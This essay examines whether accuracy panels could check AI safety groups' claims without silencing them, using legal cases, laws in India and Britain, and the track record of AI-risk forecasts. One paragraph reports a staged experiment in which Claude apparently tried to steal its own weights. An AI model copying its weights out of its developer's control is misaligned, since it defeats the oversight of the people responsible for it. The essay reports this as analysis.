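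The recipients described several harms. Encode had three employees, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said free legal help had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his career. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterward, but every insurer refused, at least one because of the dispute with OpenAI. The Midas Project had also promised confidentiality to former OpenAI employees who had talked about the company, and handing over its files would have exposed them to OpenAI.

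OpenAI got little of what it asked for. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a federal magistrate judge had blocked further demands about Musk's offer to buy the company, at least for now. Encode objected to handing over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. In October 2025 Kwon wrote that this stage of the case had ended with most of the company's questions unanswered. Musk lost the underlying lawsuit in May 2026, when a jury found that the claims came too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

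The subpoenas concerned funding and coordination, not accuracy. OpenAI did not have to claim that any group had published something false, and the groups could not have avoided the subpoenas by checking their facts more carefully.

OpenAI's demands for documents still matter for accuracy rules because they show how much such a demand can burden a small organization, even when it fails. A panel that let complainants ask for "all documents" behind a claim would give companies much the same power. OpenAI also justified its demands as a matter of accountability. An AI company complaining to a panel would do the same, so it would be hard to tell from the complaint whether the company was acting in good faith.

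There is little evidence on whether the subpoenas silenced anyone. The Midas Project kept criticizing AI companies, and its leader signed the November 2026 statement against Anthropic. Johnston thought the tactic might have worked on someone less experienced. But reporters could interview only the people who kept talking, and a group that dropped a report about OpenAI would have had no reason to announce it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* mentions the subpoenas among the things that unsettled nonprofit leaders about the company, but that doesn't show that any of them kept quiet.

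### Energy Transfer's case against Greenpeace

A North Dakota jury ruled on whether an advocacy group had told the truth. In 2016 and 2017, thousands of people protested near the Standing Rock Sioux Reservation against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, built by Energy Transfer. The company later sued three Greenpeace organizations for defamation, as well as trespass, conspiracy and other wrongs connected with the protests.

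Energy Transfer narrowed its defamation claims to nine statements before trial. By April 2024 it had withdrawn its complaints about Greenpeace's statements on water and climate, and it argued that documents on pipeline safety were therefore irrelevant, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *Energy Transfer LP v. Greenpeace International*. The state supreme court declined to intervene for the company. Complainants choose the claims they expect to win, so a verdict on nine statements is weak evidence of how accurate the whole campaign was.

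The jury found all nine statements defamatory. According to The Daily Climate's *Greenpeace verdict over pipeline protest defamation could spell problems for environmental activism*, they included claims that the company had desecrated sacred sites and that demonstrators had met with violence. One letter to the company's lenders accused it of desecrating burial grounds, an accusation The Texas Lawbook describes as made without evidence. But according to Drilled's *SLAPP update*, the disputed statements did not originate with Greenpeace, and the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe still stands behind them.

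Another disputed statement was that the pipeline crossed tribal land. The route passes just north of the reservation, through land that an 1851 treaty recognized as Sioux territory. The statement is false if "tribal land" means the current reservation, but defensible if it means land the tribe says the United States took in breach of a treaty. A careful writer would have specified which. Greenpeace could also have attributed the charge of desecration to the tribe, which was better placed to make it.

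Rewording would have cost Greenpeace far less than the judgment that followed. In March 2025 the jury ordered it to pay about $667 million, including $250 million for defamation. In October 2025 Judge James Gion cut the total to $345 million because some damages were duplicated and some claims had no evidence. He reduced the defamation award to $50 million but left intact $149 million for damage on the ground, according to KSJB. Gion entered the final judgment in February 2026 with 11% annual interest, about $38 million a year, which is more than most AI safety groups spend.

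Greenpeace asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that jurors came from a county that depended on the energy industry and had bad memories of the protests. Judge Gion refused on November 2, 2026, noting that each juror had sworn to be impartial. Greenpeace will appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026).

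Greenpeace calls the whole case a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation), a suit brought mainly to exhaust or frighten a critic. Energy Transfer answers that a jury unanimously held Greenpeace responsible for harm it caused. Both descriptions could be partly right. Most of the reduced judgment is for things other than defamation, so the case is not simply a punishment for inaccurate speech. But other campaign groups that read about it will notice the $50 million for nine statements and may decide to say less about pipelines.

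A judgment of this size also discourages corrections. In 1995 Greenpeace wrote to Shell to apologize for its mistake about the Brent Spar. Today a lawyer might well advise against sending such a letter because the other side could use it in court. Many states, including North Dakota, reduce this problem by limiting damages when a publisher promptly corrects a false statement. An accuracy scheme needs a similar protection because it depends on groups that are willing to admit errors.

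### What US law allows

American courts have mostly been wary of letting officials punish falsehood, partly because of a lawsuit over a civil rights advertisement. In 1960 supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. bought a page in The New York Times describing the mistreatment of protesters in the South. The ad contained several small errors. It said the police had arrested King seven times rather than four, and it misnamed the song students had sung at a demonstration. A city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000.

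The Supreme Court overturned the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that a public official suing for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended the rule to other public figures. A critic who makes an honest mistake about a prominent company may therefore owe no damages, but may have to go through years of litigation to establish that.

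*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) went further in protecting false speech. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against such claims. The court struck the law down. Four justices rejected the idea that a statement loses constitutional protection merely because it is false, and suggested the government could publish a list of medal winners instead. Two others agreed with the result on narrower grounds. Governments can still punish fraud, perjury and defamation, where a falsehood does a specific kind of harm. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law that fined AI safety groups just for getting a number wrong.

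Ohio had a law closer to an accuracy panel. It banned knowingly or recklessly false statements about candidates and let anyone complain to a state elections commission. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned billboards accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. The group based this on his vote for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the commission, and a panel of its members voted 2 to 1 that the complaint deserved a full hearing. The billboard owner refused to put up the ad after Driehaus's lawyer threatened legal action. Driehaus then lost the election and dropped the complaint.

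The billboards did not go up, even though the commission never decided whether the claim was false. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the group to challenge the law, and a federal appeals court struck it down two years later. The appeals court objected that the commission did not screen out frivolous complaints before making speakers answer them, and might not rule before election day. The law also covered trivial falsehoods and companies that only carried the message.

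The dispute over whether the health care law paid for abortions was about how to read a complicated statute. That claim was therefore harder to judge than the one about jail under California's SB 1047, which anyone could check against the definition of perjury. A panel on AI claims should be ready to report that a reading of a law is disputed, without declaring it true or false.

The Constitution restrains governments much more than private complainants. According to Just Security, federal courts have blocked the Federal Trade Commission's demands for information as likely unconstitutional retaliation in at least three cases. Protection against lawsuits by companies comes mainly from anti-SLAPP laws, which most states have. These laws typically let a defendant sued over speech on a public issue ask for early dismissal. The company must then show that its case has some merit before it can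 run up the defendant's costs, and if it fails, it often has to pay the defendant's legal fees.

North Dakota has no such law. Greenpeace International therefore sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands, relying on a 2024 European Union directive against abusive lawsuits. In May 2026 the North Dakota Supreme Court ruled that parts of the Dutch case were a vexatious attempt to reopen questions the jury had settled, although the chief justice dissented. Judge Gion then ordered Greenpeace International to withdraw any claim that the North Dakota case had no legal basis. An AI safety group's protection can likewise depend on where a company chooses to sue it.

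### Accountability laws in India and Britain

Governments can usually restrict advocacy groups without accusing them of lying. India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010, for example, requires nonprofits to register with the government before receiving money from abroad and to report how they spend it. The law's stated purpose is to protect the national interest, and such rules can sound like ordinary financial transparency.

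In 2014 the Indian press published a leaked intelligence report claiming that foreign-funded campaigns against coal, nuclear power and other projects were cutting economic growth by two to three percentage points a year. In January 2015 officials stopped the Greenpeace campaigner Priya Pillai from flying to London to brief British members of parliament about a planned coal mine. The Delhi High Court ruled that the officials had no right to stop Pillai. The government still suspended Greenpeace India's registration that April and canceled it in September, citing problems with its accounts and harm to the country's economic interests.

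Amendments in 2020 barred nonprofits from passing foreign money to one another and capped their administrative spending at 20%. Amnesty's Indian branch closed that September after the government froze its bank accounts. Officials said Amnesty had brought in foreign money unlawfully, while Amnesty called the freeze a reprisal for its reports on police conduct and on Kashmir. More than 20,000 organizations have lost their registration since the early 2010s, many for failing to file returns, so it is hard to say how many cancellations were political.

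Many countries have laws like India's. Dupuy, Ron and Prakash found in 2016 that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries had adopted laws restricting foreign funding of nonprofits over the previous two decades. Almost every organization breaks some paperwork rules, so a hostile government can use those rules against its critics. An accuracy scheme for AI safety groups would carry the same risk if a government made membership a condition of registration or tax exemption.

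Britain's Lobbying Act of 2014 is a milder case, and the evidence on its effects comes from a country where groups could complain freely. The Act required campaign groups to register with the Electoral Commission if they spent more than £20,000 in England, or £10,000 elsewhere in the United Kingdom, on activities that could reasonably be regarded as intended to influence voters. The rules normally covered the full year before a general election. The Act also cut the maximum a group could spend by more than half.

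The rules could cover a group even if it did not intend to influence voters. A charity criticizing a policy on homelessness had to guess whether the commission would see this as criticism of the party behind the policy. The snap election of June 2017 made this worse, because the regulated year had begun ten months before the election was announced. The commission fined Greenpeace £30,000 for refusing to register before the 2015 election.

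A commission of inquiry under Richard Harries, a former bishop of Oxford, collected charities' accounts of that election and concluded that the Act had made some of them cut back or avoid campaigns. The Sheila McKechnie Foundation, which trains campaigners, reported similar effects in 2018. Most of the organizations giving these accounts opposed the Act, and nobody could count the campaigns that never happened or establish how many would have been accurate. Some support comes from a less interested source, the Conservative peer Robin Hodgson, who reviewed the rules for the government and recommended in 2016 that they apply only to groups that actually intended to influence voters, and only for four months. The government did not change the law.

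The experiment with Italian politicians gives better evidence because it measured behavior rather than self-reports. After a public correction, the politicians made fewer verifiable statements, even though they faced no fine or lawsuit. Even the mildest accuracy rule will therefore probably deter some useful claims, and a scheme has to remove enough false ones to make up for that loss.

### Features that protect dissent

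These cases suggest how to design a scheme that would correct AI safety groups without silencing them. Companies should be able to complain, because they often know where the errors are. Government agencies should not, because a government may be able to accuse a group, investigate it and cut off its funding, as India's could. A complaint should have to identify a published sentence and explain what is wrong with it, and the panel could then ask only for the evidence behind that sentence. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have challenged a figure in a report by The Midas Project but could not have asked who had talked to the group. The scheme would need to protect confidential sources separately, perhaps by letting one panel member inspect a document without giving the complainant a copy.

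Accuracy rules have to exempt opinions, predictions and value judgments, but not the facts they rest on. The British advertising regulator was able to clear offensive campaigns on abortion and dairy farming because it looked only at the facts. Minority scientific views need the same protection. A group that thinks most experts underestimate the danger from AI should be free to say so, as long as it doesn't claim that most experts agree with it. The panel would then judge how the group describes the evidence, and would allow an unpopular interpretation of good evidence.

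Heavy penalties deter true claims as well as false ones, especially when a group can't predict how a judge will rule. Even a small chance of a ruinous penalty may be enough to stop people from publishing. The penalty for a first error should therefore be a published correction. A panel could add a public finding against a group that repeats the error or refuses to correct it, but it should not be able to impose fines or order a group to stop campaigning. Funders would also have to agree not to withdraw a grant over one adverse ruling, because losing the grant would turn a mild penalty into a severe one.

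Companies also must not be able to use a correction as evidence in a lawsuit against the organization that made the claim. The Minnesota News Council, which heard complaints about news coverage until 2011, required complainants to give up their right to sue over the story. A panel on AI claims could ask the same of companies. Some would refuse and sue instead, as they can today, but those that accepted could get at most a correction.

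An appeal helps only if it comes in time. The Ohio panel's preliminary vote caused damage just before an election, and the group had no ruling to appeal. An AI panel should not announce that a complaint looks plausible before it has heard the reply, and the disputed claim should stay up until the panel rules. Nobody who took part in the first decision should hear the appeal. To protect dissent inside campaign groups, it would also help to let staff of the accused group give evidence independently. Some of Amnesty's employees objected to its release on Ukraine before it came out, and an accuracy rule gives such employees something to cite when their managers disagree.

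The scheme should bear most of the costs. It could reject weak complaints before asking for a reply, which the Ohio commission did not do, and pay for an adviser when a group is too small to have a lawyer. A company that knowingly files baseless complaints could be made to pay the group's expenses, following the example of anti-SLAPP laws. Groups could also ask for advice before publishing, so that careful ones don't have to guess how the panel will read a sentence. British advertisers can get such advice free from the body that writes their code.

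With these limits, a panel would have little power over a group determined to mislead people. The group could ignore the ruling, leave the scheme and tell its supporters that industry had captured the judges. Anyone proposing stronger penalties would have to explain how to prevent companies and governments from using them to punish critics.

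## Can claims about future AI risk be checked?

Exempting predictions from a panel's rulings protects dissent, but it also exempts the warning AI safety groups most want people to hear, which is that AI could drive humanity extinct. Nobody would be alive to confirm that forecast if it came true. As long as humanity survives, the people who gave the warning can say that the danger still lies ahead or that governments averted it by listening.

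When a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, it can look like a false alarm afterward. This happened with the millennium bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers spent much of the 1990s rewriting them so that they wouldn't read 2000 as 1900. New Year's Day passed with few problems, and many people decided that the work had been unnecessary. Skeptics could point to countries such as Italy, which had prepared less and also had few problems, though those countries used software that others had repaired. Warnings about human extinction can't be checked by comparing countries in this way, because extinction would affect all of them.

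Forecasters can avoid part of this difficulty by stating a condition. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has made its predictions conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible. If governments agree to a pause, those predictions will no longer apply, so they won't count as false.

### What a checker can examine now

A checker can start by establishing what a quoted probability refers to. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) included this figure alongside other estimates, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Of these three, only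 Hubinger's figure comes with a time period. Amodei's covers bad outcomes in general, so a campaigner who cited it as a 25% chance of extinction would be overstating his claim.

Sometimes there is no clear probability to check. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that nobody can tell how likely the company thinks this is. Some of its statements, such as "we expect", imply more than 50%, but others do not. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

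A checker can also look for gaps in the reasoning, as 1a3orn did with the missing control groups in the bioweapons dispute. Another option is to look for predictions about the nearer future that follow from the same view. In a November 2026 debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). By "intelligence explosion" they meant a burst of progress that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

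For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, and Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If robots are still slow at folding laundry at the end of 2027, Erdil will have been too optimistic about progress, and Kokotajlo much more so.

Predictions like these mainly test claims about how fast AI is improving. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and a robot that folds laundry would not resolve that disagreement. A group that has been right about the speed of progress deserves some trust on timing, but it still needs separate evidence that the systems will be dangerous.

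### Whether experts put AI "on par with nuclear war"

ControlAI's headline about nuclear war is a claim about what experts have said, so anyone can check it today. The group repeats the claim on a second campaign page, *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, and quotes the 2023 CAIS statement directly underneath as the experts' warning. The signatories asked the world to give priority to reducing the chance that AI wipes out humanity, "alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

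The first half of ControlAI's headline is fair. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Few people would deny that these are top experts. The statement they signed mentions extinction, so ControlAI didn't add that.

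A signatory could agree with every word of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* and still think AI much more or much less likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction. The Center says it kept the text succinct to open up discussion and to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, so the statement can't also serve as a measurement of risk.

In ControlAI's defense, CAIS made the same leap first. The CAIS press release announced that top scientists had warned of a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Fortune's headline that day used "on par with" (Bove 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*). ControlAI therefore probably repeated a common paraphrase. But the experts signed the statement, not the press release, and the headline attributes the comparison to them.

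The paraphrase is a fairly small overclaim and is easy to fix. "Top experts say preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing nuclear war" would be accurate and nearly as alarming. The group should also give the year, because "say" suggests a current view and the statement is more than three years old.

Surveys are a better way to find out what researchers in general believe than public statements, because people choose whether to sign a statement. A 2022 survey of researchers who work on language processing came close to testing ControlAI's comparison. In it, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The main sample was 327 people, about 5% of those eligible. Agreeing that such a catastrophe is plausible is also a weaker claim than saying that the two risks are on a par.

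The research project AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in late 2023. It received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The mean was about 14%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the version of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

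A campaigner could accurately write that the typical researcher who answered in 2023 saw a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. "Half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction" would be wrong in at least three ways. It uses the top of the range, leaves out disempowerment, and assumes that the people who replied represent the 85% who didn't. Worried researchers may have been more eager to reply, or too busy to, and nobody knows which effect was larger. Both surveys also predate most of the progress that has since changed people's minds.

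### Calibration and the Brier score

Once a forecast's deadline has passed, a checker can score it. The usual method is the Brier score, which takes the probability the forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. A lower score is better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while one who gave it 60% scores 0.36. If the event does happen, the first forecaster scores 0.01 and the second 0.16. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

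Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a campaigner correctly thinks a bill has a 60% chance of passing, saying 60% will score 0.24 on average, while saying 90% to sound more urgent will score a worse 0.33.

One forecast proves little because even when an excellent forecaster gives events a 90% chance, about one in ten of them should not happen. Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events occur, so it takes many forecasts to measure. If a group gave 90% to each of 20 unrelated events, about 18 should happen. If the group were well calibrated, 15 or fewer would happen only about 4% of the time.

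Forecasts about AI are usually related. If progress slows, predictions about test scores, company revenue and job losses may all fail together, so 20 failed forecasts could reflect one mistake. Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

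Few organizations in AI publish a record of their forecasts that others could check. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is an exception. It has graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. These totals show that the report discloses its failures, but not whether its forecasters are well calibrated, because 33 hits out of 69 would be a good result for unlikely predictions and a poor one for near certainties. An advocacy group that kept a similar list should record the date of each prediction, its probability and who will decide whether it came true.

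The Brier score is almost useless for judging forecasts of human extinction. If humanity survives until 2036, a person who gave a 10% chance of extinction by then will score 0.01, and a person who gave 0.1% will score practically zero. Both scores are excellent, although the first person thought extinction was a hundred times more likely.

### How the AI 2027 forecasts have held up

The AI Futures Project has done more than most to let people check its forecasts. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. The team said it aimed for predictive accuracy. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific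 ones are worth making even when each is unlikely.

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* to be a confident prediction. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but they thought it would more likely than not arrive later. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which there is a 50% chance, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. In early 2026, The Guardian and other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed the timeline. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several of them had compared the old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, but the comparison made the change look larger. The authors admitted that they hadn't displayed their medians very prominently.

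| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Publication of the scenario |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | Little change |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in AI coding |
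| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for the whole team) | Same | Evidence from inside Anthropic |

The team has also graded its own predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, on quantitative measures, AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on a test of fixing software bugs would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The leading companies were within two months of each other, whereas the scenario had put the leader three to nine months ahead.

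Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which other forecasters also overestimated progress on the bug-fixing test, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%. But they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. So "AI progress was slower than expected" and "AI progress was faster than expected" can both be accurate, depending on what the speaker measured.

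People who grade their own forecasts have many chances to be lenient. The team headlined the 65% figure, which came from averaging within categories first, rather than the more flattering 75% that a plain average of the individual predictions would have given. In August 2026 it put the pace at 70–90%, but by then it had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which it had missed. The team disclosed this change, which may have improved the grade.

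The grade can also depend on which version of a prediction counts. The team had shared an erroneous graph of how long a coding task AI would be able to complete. By early 2026, AI was progressing at 0.66 times the pace on the published graph but 1.04 times the pace the team's model implied. In 2025, a pseudonymous critic had already shown that a graph the team had publicized didn't represent typical results from its model. After this critique, the team apologized and withdrew one of its arguments. For accountability, the published graph should count because that is what readers saw.

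#### The revision of November 2026

The biggest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

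In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now thought that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also called for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

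METR's estimate also suggests that the team's earlier forecasting was poor. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of its model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If the 1.7 figure is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. The error was toward too little alarm, so AI safety forecasters do not always exaggerate.

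The 1.7 figure is uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt the conclusions people were drawing from them. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive would probably give them more computing power, so some of the speed-up may have come from the extra computing power.

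Tadepalli also questioned how much AI was helping individual researchers. Some calculations had assumed that it made them seven times as fast. Tadepalli worked out that, if so, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. However, they were comparing the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

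Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR studied only AI research. An AI that is superb at improving AI might still lack the data it needs to match the best experts in other fields. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often give this as their reason, and METR's findings at Anthropic are not evidence for or against it.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) suggests a more limited check, using a written threshold so that both sides are at least arguing about the same thing. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold,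 while Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, thinks it already has.

In its August review, the team called the scenario's section on mid-2026 more of a miss, because China's government had not merged its AI companies' projects as in the story. Anthropic and OpenAI were also less secure than the story's leading company. The scenario was fairly close on that company's value, which it put at $2.5 trillion in 2026. In September, Axios reported that Anthropic could be valued at $2 trillion in its coming share sale.

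A campaign group that quoted any of these forecasts without a date would have been outdated within months. In December 2026 it could accurately say that the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, but it should add that others who read the same evidence are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than only a possibility.

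### The charge of crying wolf

Critics often accuse AI safety advocates of raising false alarms. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose has said that people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because new AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Checking who gave each warning and what they predicted helps to show whether the accusation is fair.

Some of the best-known examples of failed predictions about AI risk don't hold up. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 over concerns about misinformation and similar misuse, though people still cite this as a false alarm about the end of the world. OpenAI is also a company, not an advocacy group. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, and the CAIS statement said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority. Neither gave a date for a catastrophe, so the lack of one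 so far doesn't prove either wrong. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in five to 20 years, a period that doesn't begin until 2028.

Vague warnings about future AI risk are hard to prove wrong, but their vagueness also limits how much credit the people who make them can claim. Someone who never names a date can always say the predicted harm is still to come, and critics can reasonably find that suspicious.

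Some warnings about AI risk deserve criticism. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, proposed strict controls on models that it thought could pose an existential risk if badly misaligned, starting at 10²³ computing operations for training. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download, and no catastrophe followed. The proposal was a precaution rather than a prediction, but the threshold was too low, and legislators who remember it may be slower to believe the next one proposed.

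After researchers published an experiment on Anthropic's Claude in late 2024, a popular social media account announced that Anthropic had caught Claude trying to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a model. The post left out that the researchers had set up the situation. One of them objected that readers might think it had happened outside an experiment, while others defended the post as an ordinary summary. The omission was misleading because the missing fact would have changed what most readers concluded.

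Forecasts of rapid progress have a mixed record. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade.

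Kokotajlo published an earlier forecast in 2021, covering the years to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date could have taken it for a slightly garbled history. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can compare the 2021 text with what happened.

Some warnings about specific dangers have proved at least partly correct. AI 2027 said that by late 2025 AI would be a good hacker and could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. The AI 2027 team graded this in February 2026 and found that AI was very strong at helping people hack, though it was unclear how well AI could hack on its own. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to stricter biological safeguards. These precautions show that the companies took the danger seriously, but not that anyone had built a weapon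 with AI's help.

Events have neither confirmed nor refuted the extinction warning. If the true chance of extinction from AI were 10% over a decade, spread evenly across the years, humanity would still have about a 97% chance of surviving the first three years, so surviving them is almost no evidence against the warning. Most people who give such numbers expect the danger to come later, when AI is more capable, which makes surviving the early years even weaker evidence.

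## Would AI safety groups join, and who would judge and pay?

A voluntary scheme can check only the groups that join it, and some campaigners think joining would be a mistake. They doubt that a movement trying to change the law can succeed if it is careful about every claim, though they don't defend lying.

### Whether accuracy costs influence

An early argument about this began in September 2023, when Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI's US branch, announced a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco. Meta had released AI models that anyone could download and strip of their safeguards. Elmore (2023), in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, called these models "fundamentally unsafe". The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that they were far less dangerous than the systems most people in AI safety feared. Ngo wrote that using "unsafe" for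 both would make the field look like "miscalibrated alarmists", and that in five or ten years its false warnings would count against its proposals.

A commenter called simeon_c replied that no social movement had ever been well calibrated. The commenter said climate campaigners had given large parts of the European public an exaggerated picture, and that their alarmism had probably helped them succeed. Tyler Johnston, who later founded The Midas Project, had seen animal welfare protests with vague messages win quite detailed policies. Johnston thought most of the public hears only that a company's AI is bad, so precision matters more when advocates negotiate with companies or help write laws. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that some activists still want to copy the climate movement, while others disagree.

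However, simeon_c was offering an impression and asked whether anyone knew of research on the question. Even if every successful movement exaggerated, many failed ones probably did too, so the pattern wouldn't show that exaggeration helps. Greenpeace won the Brent Spar campaign after publishing a badly wrong figure for the oil on board, but it did so only days before Shell gave in. Slogans are also hard to keep away from legislators. ControlAI pays for videos and also briefs lawmakers, whose aides can watch the videos.

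Leahy and Gabe, who want to halt AGI development, think the AI safety movement is too timid. They write that many people in it privately want a halt too, but publicly support milder policies to seem reasonable. They call this lying because it predictably leaves others with a false belief. They also think it backfires, because politicians then hear that only a fringe wants a halt. One reader answered that someone who would prefer a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference.

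In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that blunt warnings also persuade better, citing advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Of about seven national security professionals approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. Soares admits that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. After SB 1047, the California AI bill, was vetoed, one of its drafters concluded instead that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares thinks politicians mistook the bill for ordinary industry regulation because it required little more than annual reports, but acknowledges that both explanations fit the veto.

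A candid speaker can still be wrong about the facts. In the discussion of the essay, Soares wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the issue thought the danger was really small. A reader pointed to a well-known skeptic who had estimated it at around 1%, and Soares replied that the wording allowed for exceptions.

Other people in the movement worry more about groups that exaggerate harms AI already causes. When ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes, critics accused it of inflating the problem with cherry-picked statistics and suspected that it mainly wanted to slow AI down. A defender replied that a longer report set out the campaign's arguments, and asked which parts were misleading. Some of the campaign's claims were easy to test, such as that a deepfake needs only one photo or ten seconds of someone's voice. If a group exaggerates a harm it cares little about, people who find out may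 also doubt what it says about extinction.

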